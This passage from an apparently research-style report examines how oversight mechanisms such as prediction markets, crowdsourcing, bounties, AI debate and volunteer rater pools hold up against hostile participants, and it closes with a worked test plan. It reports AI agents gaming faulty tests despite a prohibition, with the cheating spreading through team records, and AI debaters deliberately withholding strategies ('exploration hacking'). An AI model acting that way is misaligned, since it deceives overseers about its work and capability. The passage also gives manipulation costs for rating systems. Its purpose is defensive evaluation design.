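| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders therefore resisted the manipulation but had undone less than half of it after two months. Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered faster, reversing 33% of the price change in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Recovery was also faster when another forecasting site covered the same question, probably because traders could check the price against an outside estimate. The evidence for both differences is only suggestive.

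In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 110 markets that used a currency traders could exchange for dollars. They spent an average of $15.72 to move a price by four points, which gives a rough cost of manipulation. The markets were small, with about 14 traders each at the time, and the same price change would cost far more in a large market. It might also last longer there, because other traders would need more money to reverse it. The researchers made only one trade in each market, so a determined manipulator could probably do more.

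Suspicion of manipulation can lead to worse decisions even if nobody manipulates the price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers could use market prices to choose a policy. Managers who suspected manipulation trusted the prices too little and made worse choices. A count of failures based only on the accuracy of a mechanism's output would leave out this harm.

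Confidence in crowd projects has similarly fallen. In 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 for reassembling shredded documents and answering questions about them. A team from the University of California, San Diego let anyone move pieces on a shared online board. Its volunteers solved the first three of five puzzles in four days. On the third puzzle, they fixed 86% of honest mistakes within ten minutes.

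Saboteurs arrived during the fourth puzzle. In less than an hour, one of them used 416 moves to destroy what 342 people had built over 38 hours with more than 39,000 moves. The team restored the board from a backup, but activity fell sharply, no new volunteers joined, and the team never finished the puzzle. Rutherford and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the sabotage.

The activity records suggest that there were only two saboteurs, fewer than 1% of the people working on that puzzle. Breaking the majority vote in the earlier example required 17%. Far fewer were enough here because every move on the shared board took effect at once, before anyone could check or outvote it. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) explains that such puzzles take little effort to attack because destroying progress is much easier than making it.

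An earlier DARPA challenge shows that checking reports can help. In 2009 the agency placed ten red weather balloons at secret locations across the United States. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found all ten within nine hours by rewarding people for reports and for recruiting others. Some people sent false reports, including faked photographs with impostors dressed as DARPA officials. To detect these, the team inspected the photographs and compared each reporter's internet address with the claimed location.

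### What distorts the count

The table probably overstates the failure rate, because public failures are hard to hide and people rarely write about uneventful years. Stenberg wrote at length about curl's bad year, but the Ruby and Rails bounties attracted little attention in 2025 because nothing unusual happened to them. Some failures do stay hidden, since OpenAI's private bounty requires participants to keep their findings secret and Meta doesn't let outsiders examine the data behind its notes.

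If researchers mainly publish tests with cooperative participants that went well, some later results will look worse even when the participants are the same. This publication bias is less of a concern for research on debate than for research on nudges, because Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in 2022 in which debate didn't help. But nobody knows how many unsuccessful tests of other mechanisms remain unpublished.

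Operators also repair their mechanisms, so whether a mechanism counts as a failure depends on when it is judged. curl's confirmed rate counts as a failure in 2025 and a recovery in April 2026. Twitter replaced Birdwatch's original publication rule before most of the world could join, which may have prevented a failure that would otherwise be in the table. A mechanism's survival after several repairs shows that its operator can adapt, but not that the original test was right.

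Finally, the participants and the system often change together, as they did between Anthropic's invited bounty and its public contest. Most operators admit everyone on the day they launch a new version. The Kenyan trial avoided confusing the effects of the two changes by assigning schools at random to the two organizations.

### The range that remains

The failure rate depends heavily on reasonable choices about which results to include and how to classify them. If curl's later recovery counts as a success and the early jailbreak pair is excluded because the classifiers changed, three of ten results failed. If the three pairs in which someone recruited the second group are excluded instead, and weakened results count as failures, six of eight failed. The rate could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, even before accounting for chance and for the three rows that come from Community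 Notes.

Knowing the type of claim narrows this range more than knowing the mechanism does. Judgments by honest, invited people usually carried over to other invited people, although the second group rarely had much to gain by lying. Open mechanisms often kept producing good individual results, but they had trouble handling the volume of submissions or getting enough people to judge each one. Claims that nobody can defeat a safeguard held up worst, both in the jailbreak tests and in the wider record of machine-learning defenses.

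No pair in the table covers a debate panel or a pool of paid raters that people with a large stake in the outcome could freely join. The only evidence for those cases comes from calculations of breakdown shares and a few simulations.

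## How an evaluation should model its participants

An operator should test a debate panel or a rater pool with people who have a large stake in the outcome before opening it to them. The operator has to recruit or simulate these people, and the test's result will depend on what the operator assumes about them.

### Describing the participants

An evaluation should state who can join, how many accounts one person could hold, and what each person gains from each outcome. It should then give every type of participant a goal, some knowledge, a budget and an ability to adapt. For a scheme in which volunteers judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, the list might look like this:

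| Participant | Goal | Knowledge | Budget | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful volunteer | Judge correctly | The public rules | Ten minutes a day | Learns from feedback |
| Careless volunteer | Finish quickly | Part of the rules | One minute a day | None |
| Partisan volunteer | Correct the other side's errors | The public rules | An hour a day | Chooses what to rate |
| Organized group | Change verdicts about one company | The scoring formula and one another's votes | 20 accounts and $500 | Changes tactics after each result |
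| Automated rater | Whatever its owner wants | Whatever its owner knows | Thousands of ratings a day | Depends on its owner |

A mistake in a single column can reverse the result. Some machine-learning defenses, for example, stopped most fixed attacks but few adaptive ones.

An evaluation should also put the different types of participants in the same group. Testing honest participants and attackers separately can't show how many attackers the honest participants could outvote. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) replaced 10% of the raters in real rating data with simulated ones who copied a language model's answers, and another 10% with two other kinds of naive cheater. The human raters scored higher on average than every kind of cheater, so the scoring method could help to tell them apart. But the cheaters followed fixed rules, so the test can't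 show what they would do once they understood the scoring.

An evaluation should also model how participants get their tasks. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of scientific peer review, points out that most earlier simulations with AI reviewers began after the reviewers had received their papers, so they left out bidding, in which reviewers state which papers they want and colluders can try to obtain one another's work.

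### Raising the hostile share

Evaluators can start with only honest participants, then gradually replace them with hostile ones until the output is worthless. They should plot error against the share of hostile participants, because reporting only the share at which the mechanism fails doesn't show how it behaves before that point. When Truong and colleagues did this for the Community Notes algorithm, errors stayed relatively low until about a tenth of raters were hostile, then rose abruptly. Such an abrupt rise gives operators little warning, whereas a steady one would leave them time to react.

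A mechanism that survives this test should face a harder one. At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues repeatedly tested and revised their debate rules. When a set of rules failed, they described the problem with a concrete example, designed a fix and ran more debates. If the rules worked reliably, they planned to "try harder to break them" with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty. They would count the rules as a success only if honesty kept winning against the most devious strategies anyone could produce. One question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won could be enough for a negative result. They had not yet run the harder tests because they were still finding failures easily.

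When they didn't know the best way to settle a detail, they left it to the dishonest debater. For example, the dishonest debater chose which disputed objection the next round would cover. If the honest debater wins under that rule, they should also win under a fairer one. Other evaluators can do the same: if an operator hasn't decided whether raters will see earlier votes, the test should let the hostile raters see them. A failure under such a rule is less informative than a success, because a better design might have prevented it.

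### What to measure

Honest error is how often the mechanism is wrong when everyone cooperates. A low average can hide many errors on one subject, where an attacker would have the easiest task. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. In their safety case for debate, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences, then ask whether that many would be acceptable in the setting.

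The breakdown share is misleading when hostile participants can choose their targets. Ten hostile accounts are only 5% of a pool of 200, but if they all rate an item that 15 honest people have rated, they supply 40% of its ratings.

Workload is the time that staff spend checking what the mechanism sends them. It can rise sharply while accuracy stays high, as it did at curl in 2026. Recorded hours can understate the problem because they stop rising once the staff have no time left, so evaluators should also count the unchecked cases.

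The cost of manipulation means little until evaluators compare it with what the outcome is worth. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) makes this comparison for ERC-8004, a system that lets AI agents register on a blockchain and collect public ratings. Owners can't rate their own agents from the registered account, but they can from a new one. The system averages the ratings and puts almost no limit on their size.

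One rating was typically enough to raise an agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains in the study, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much. Xiong and colleagues recommend making a score more expensive to influence as the value it controls rises. They did not show that manipulated scores cost anyone money, and payments received are only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. The most attractive targets had also received far more than the median agent, since the mean was $16.74.

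A high breakdown share gives little protection if accounts and ratings are this cheap. If the system used a median instead of a mean, an attacker would need to control about half of an agent's ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, and adding that many more at the price on Base would cost about $4.

Evaluators should also report manipulation cost alongside accuracy, since a mechanism can be hard to manipulate because it ignores most of its input. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for markets where AI agents buy services, reports both. To capture the top recommendation for all 813 buyers in its data, an attacker would have to spend about $8,300, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. Under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose, the attack would cost $358. Anduin's top recommendation was correct 22.8% of the time, and the alternatives were either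 cheap to manipulate or less accurate.

The cost of a fake account also varies by country and over time. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying a fake account by phone cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain in the year to July 2025. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. A platform that accepts phone numbers from any country should assume that attackers will buy the cheapest ones that work.

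### Finding adversaries

Evaluators can obtain hostile participants in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles | Clever play within the rules | Real stakes and extra accounts |
| Pay for winning | A sustained search for weaknesses | Weaknesses that earn no payment |
| Open prize | Large numbers and unexpected skills | People who would rather use a weakness than report it |
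| Trained AI opponents | Thousands of attempts against the same judge | Strategies that training never tries |
| Simulated population | Any mixture, at low cost | Behavior that the designers didn't foresee |
| Staged opening | Real people with their own motives | Attackers who wait for higher stakes |

OpenAI's dishonest debaters were playing assigned roles, so the researchers could watch them closely and fix one problem at a time. Payment makes people search harder, but it directs them toward whatever earns the money. In Anthropic's invited bounty, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Evaluators should therefore inspect the winning entries before counting them as failures of the mechanism.

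A trained AI opponent may avoid a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. One check they suggest is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back much. They don't think anyone yet has a reliable way to rule the problem out.

A staged opening admits real people in small groups and stops if a measure chosen in advance crosses a limit. It gives the most realistic evidence, but its failures affect real users. It makes sense to use the cheaper and safer methods first and admit real users only after fixing the problems those methods reveal.

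### AI models as stand-ins for people

AI models can simulate raters who respond to what they read, so evaluators could try many mixtures of participants without recruiting anyone. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which simulated subjects reproduced about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments. But it describes the accuracy of such simulations as unclear when people must anticipate one another's choices, as strategic participants do.

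*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports how ten AI models performed as participants in reconstructions of 12 human studies, with 6,588 simulated participants in each setup. The main score estimates the share of statistical tests on which simulated and human participants would lead to the same conclusion. It ranged from 36% to 59% overall, and from 19% to 65% for strategic games. Agreement on effect size never reached 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

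The results also depended on how the researchers described the participants. Adding life stories raised GPT-5 Nano's overall score from 52% to 59% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 44% to 39%. An evaluator who tried several descriptions could therefore get different forecasts, with no way to tell which was right.

Many of these models were small or inexpensive, and newer ones may do better. However, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes research in which more capable models behaved more predictably, and research in which simulated players were more cooperative than people. An evaluation that used such cooperative simulated players would have the same main limitation as a test with cooperative participants.

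Simulated people may vary too little even when their average behavior is close to that of real people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used simulated players to repeat a large experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbors or take advantage of them. In one version, people cooperated 37% of the time and the simulated players 29%, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then leveled off. But the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for the simulated players, who also reacted differently to their neighbors' choices. The similar averages are less impressive because the researchers had picked the best match out of nine models.

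The missing variety is a serious gap because a few unusually stubborn or inventive people can decide whether an attack succeeds. Simulated debate judges may also change their minds in unrealistic ways. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated people changed their opinions realistically only when they started from real people's opinions, and less realistically as they moved away from those opinions. A debate with several rounds could move simulated judges far from where they started.

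Simulated people are better for finding possible failures than for estimating how common those failures will be. If a mechanism breaks in simulation, the operator can check whether real people could act the same way. Success in simulation is weak evidence that the mechanism is safe to open.

### Honest participants can change

Most tests give each participant a fixed type, but participants may behave differently once they see what others get away with. The Mechanical Turk workers in the candy game, for example, learned over 20 rounds to give the same useless answer, and AI agents can change their behavior much faster.

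*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Evaluators who tested these agents one at a time would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

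The difference between 7% and 94% reflects two influences, the record and a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. A later experiment isolated the effect of the record by changing only the number of accepted cheats in it. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in a third model.

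Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented later cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated, possibly because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

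Cheating also spread through 256-agent networks that each contained one planted cheater. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

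Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass the faulty test. The results therefore show how quickly cheating can spread under pressure, but not how often it starts in ordinary work.

For an evaluation, the consequence is that the hostile share can grow during the test. If it starts at *b* and a fraction *c* of the honest participants switch sides, it ends at

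*b* + *c*(1 − *b*)

If 5% of participants are hostile at first and 30% of the others turn hostile later, 33.5% are hostile by the end. If the remaining raters are each right 75% of the time and the hostile ones always vote for the wrong answer, just under half of the votes will be correct on average, so a majority vote is no longer reliable. Evaluators should therefore test participants in groups, let them see what the mechanism accepts, and measure their behavior again at the end.

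### What preparing for attackers costs

Testing against determined attackers may lead an operator to reject a mechanism that would have done a lot of good. For example, the core Community Notes algorithm broke down in simulation, but the notes that X displays are mostly accurate. Protection can also make a mechanism work less well when no one is attacking it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) compares ways of combining an account's scores. Taking the lowest score made three simulated attacks backfire unless they were small, but in every scenario it ranked honest accounts less accurately than taking an average did.

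This is a good argument against judging a mechanism only by its worst case. With the full curve, an operator can choose the rule that works best at the share of hostile participants it expects, and check how quickly results would worsen if that estimate were wrong. The operator should also compare the mechanism with the realistic alternative, which may be leaving false posts uncorrected.

Defenses can also exclude honest newcomers. Suppose 10 of 200 participants are hostile, and a filter removes 90% of them but also 10% of the honest ones. It removes nine hostile participants and 19 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the people it removes are honest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from a common source. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base without any valid rating. Some of the flagged reviewers may have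 been unrelated people who used the same source.

Evaluators can measure the harm defenses do to honest newcomers by including some in the test and reporting how many the defenses exclude. Limiting what newcomers can do, as HackerOne does with its cap on reports, is often better than refusing them entry.

Publishing a successful attack can teach others to repeat it. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the team that had proposed ERC-8004 and took its feedback into account. An evaluator can publish the curve, the cost and the assumptions but withhold the details of an attack until the operator has a fix. If the details stayed secret permanently, outsiders would be unable to check the result. Secrecy also protects little when the weakness is easy to find, such as the effect of one extreme rating on an average.

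### A plan for 200 raters

Suppose a company wants volunteers to judge whether its chatbot's answers contain factual errors. It has 200 raters and 1,000 answers a week. Software sends each answer to 15 randomly chosen raters, and the majority decides. If the winning side leads by three votes or fewer, staff spend ten minutes rechecking the answer. In a pilot with recruited volunteers, each rater was right 75% of the time.

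Before recruiting any adversaries, the company can calculate what would happen if hostile raters always voted for the wrong verdict, honest raters erred independently, and staff made no mistakes:

| Hostile share | Hostile raters | Majority is right | Answers that staff recheck | Staff hours a week | Right after rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98% | 15% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 5% | 10 | 96% | 24% | 40 | Over 99% |
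| 10% | 20 | 92% | 35% | 58 | 99% |
| 15% | 30 | 87% | 46% | 77 | 98% |
| 20% | 40 | 79% | 56% | 94 | 97% |

At a hostile share of 10%, for example, a randomly chosen vote is right 0.9 × 75% = 67.5% of the time, and the majority of 15 such votes is right about 92% of the time. The rechecks keep final accuracy high even with 40 hostile raters, but the staff need nearly four times as many hours, so the company would underestimate the damage if it looked only at the last column.

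The company then repeats each level with real people and 1,000 answers whose correct verdicts it knows. It pays the hostile raters for every verdict they change, tells them the rules, and lets them talk to one another and change tactics after each round. The honest raters see the published verdicts, so the company can learn whether any of them start to copy the attackers. If the measured accuracy is lower than the calculated figure, the attackers may have found a better tactic than always voting wrong, or the honest raters may share some mistakes.

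The company also has to estimate the cost of an account. The verifications that the University of Cambridge researchers bought for American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one provider and over 90% with another. At $0.26 per attempt, with a 21% success rate and no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24. The company requires two hours of practice before a newcomer's votes count, which adds $30 if a person's time is worth $15 an hour. An attacker who can automate the practice avoids most of this cost.

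To change a chosen verdict without triggering a recheck, an attacker needs the wrong side to lead by at least four votes. The number of accounts required for about an even chance of this depends heavily on who chooses the answers to rate:

| | Accounts needed | Cost if people do the practice | Cost if software does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers choose, and 15 honest people rate the answer | 11 | $344 | $14 |
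| Software assigns answers at random among 200 honest raters and the attacker's accounts | About 206 | $6,435 | $255 |

The company sets its decision rule before the test. It estimates that one changed verdict is worth $100 to an attacker, and its staff have 60 hours a week for rechecks. It will open the scheme only if all of these conditions hold:

- With 10% hostile raters, the majority is right at least 90% of the time, even at the low end of the margin of error.
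- At the same hostile share, rechecks take no more than 60 hours a week.
- The cheapest attack anyone finds costs at least $200.

If the test matches the calculations, random assignment passes. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error around 92% is about 1.7 points, so the low end of the range is just above 90%. The staff need 58 hours, and the cheapest attack costs $255. If volunteers could choose what to rate, the scheme would fail the last condition as soon as an attacker automated the practice.

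The pass is narrow, and the cost condition does not account for an attacker who uses the same accounts on several answers. The 206 accounts would give the attacker the same chance each time, so someone who tried to change ten verdicts could expect to change about five, gaining $500 for the same $255. The company can reduce this risk by admitting at most 20 newcomers a week. The attacker would then need at least 11 weeks to get all the accounts admitted, which would give staff time to notice.

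During the opening, the company can't observe what share of raters are hostile, so it tracks how many votes are close. It stops admitting people if staff have to recheck more than 35% of answers, the rate it calculated for when 10% of raters are hostile. Harder questions could also cause more close votes, so the company mixes in some answers with known verdicts. If raters do as well on those as before, either the new questions are harder or attackers are targeting particular answers. Staff should then check whether the close votes cluster on one subject.
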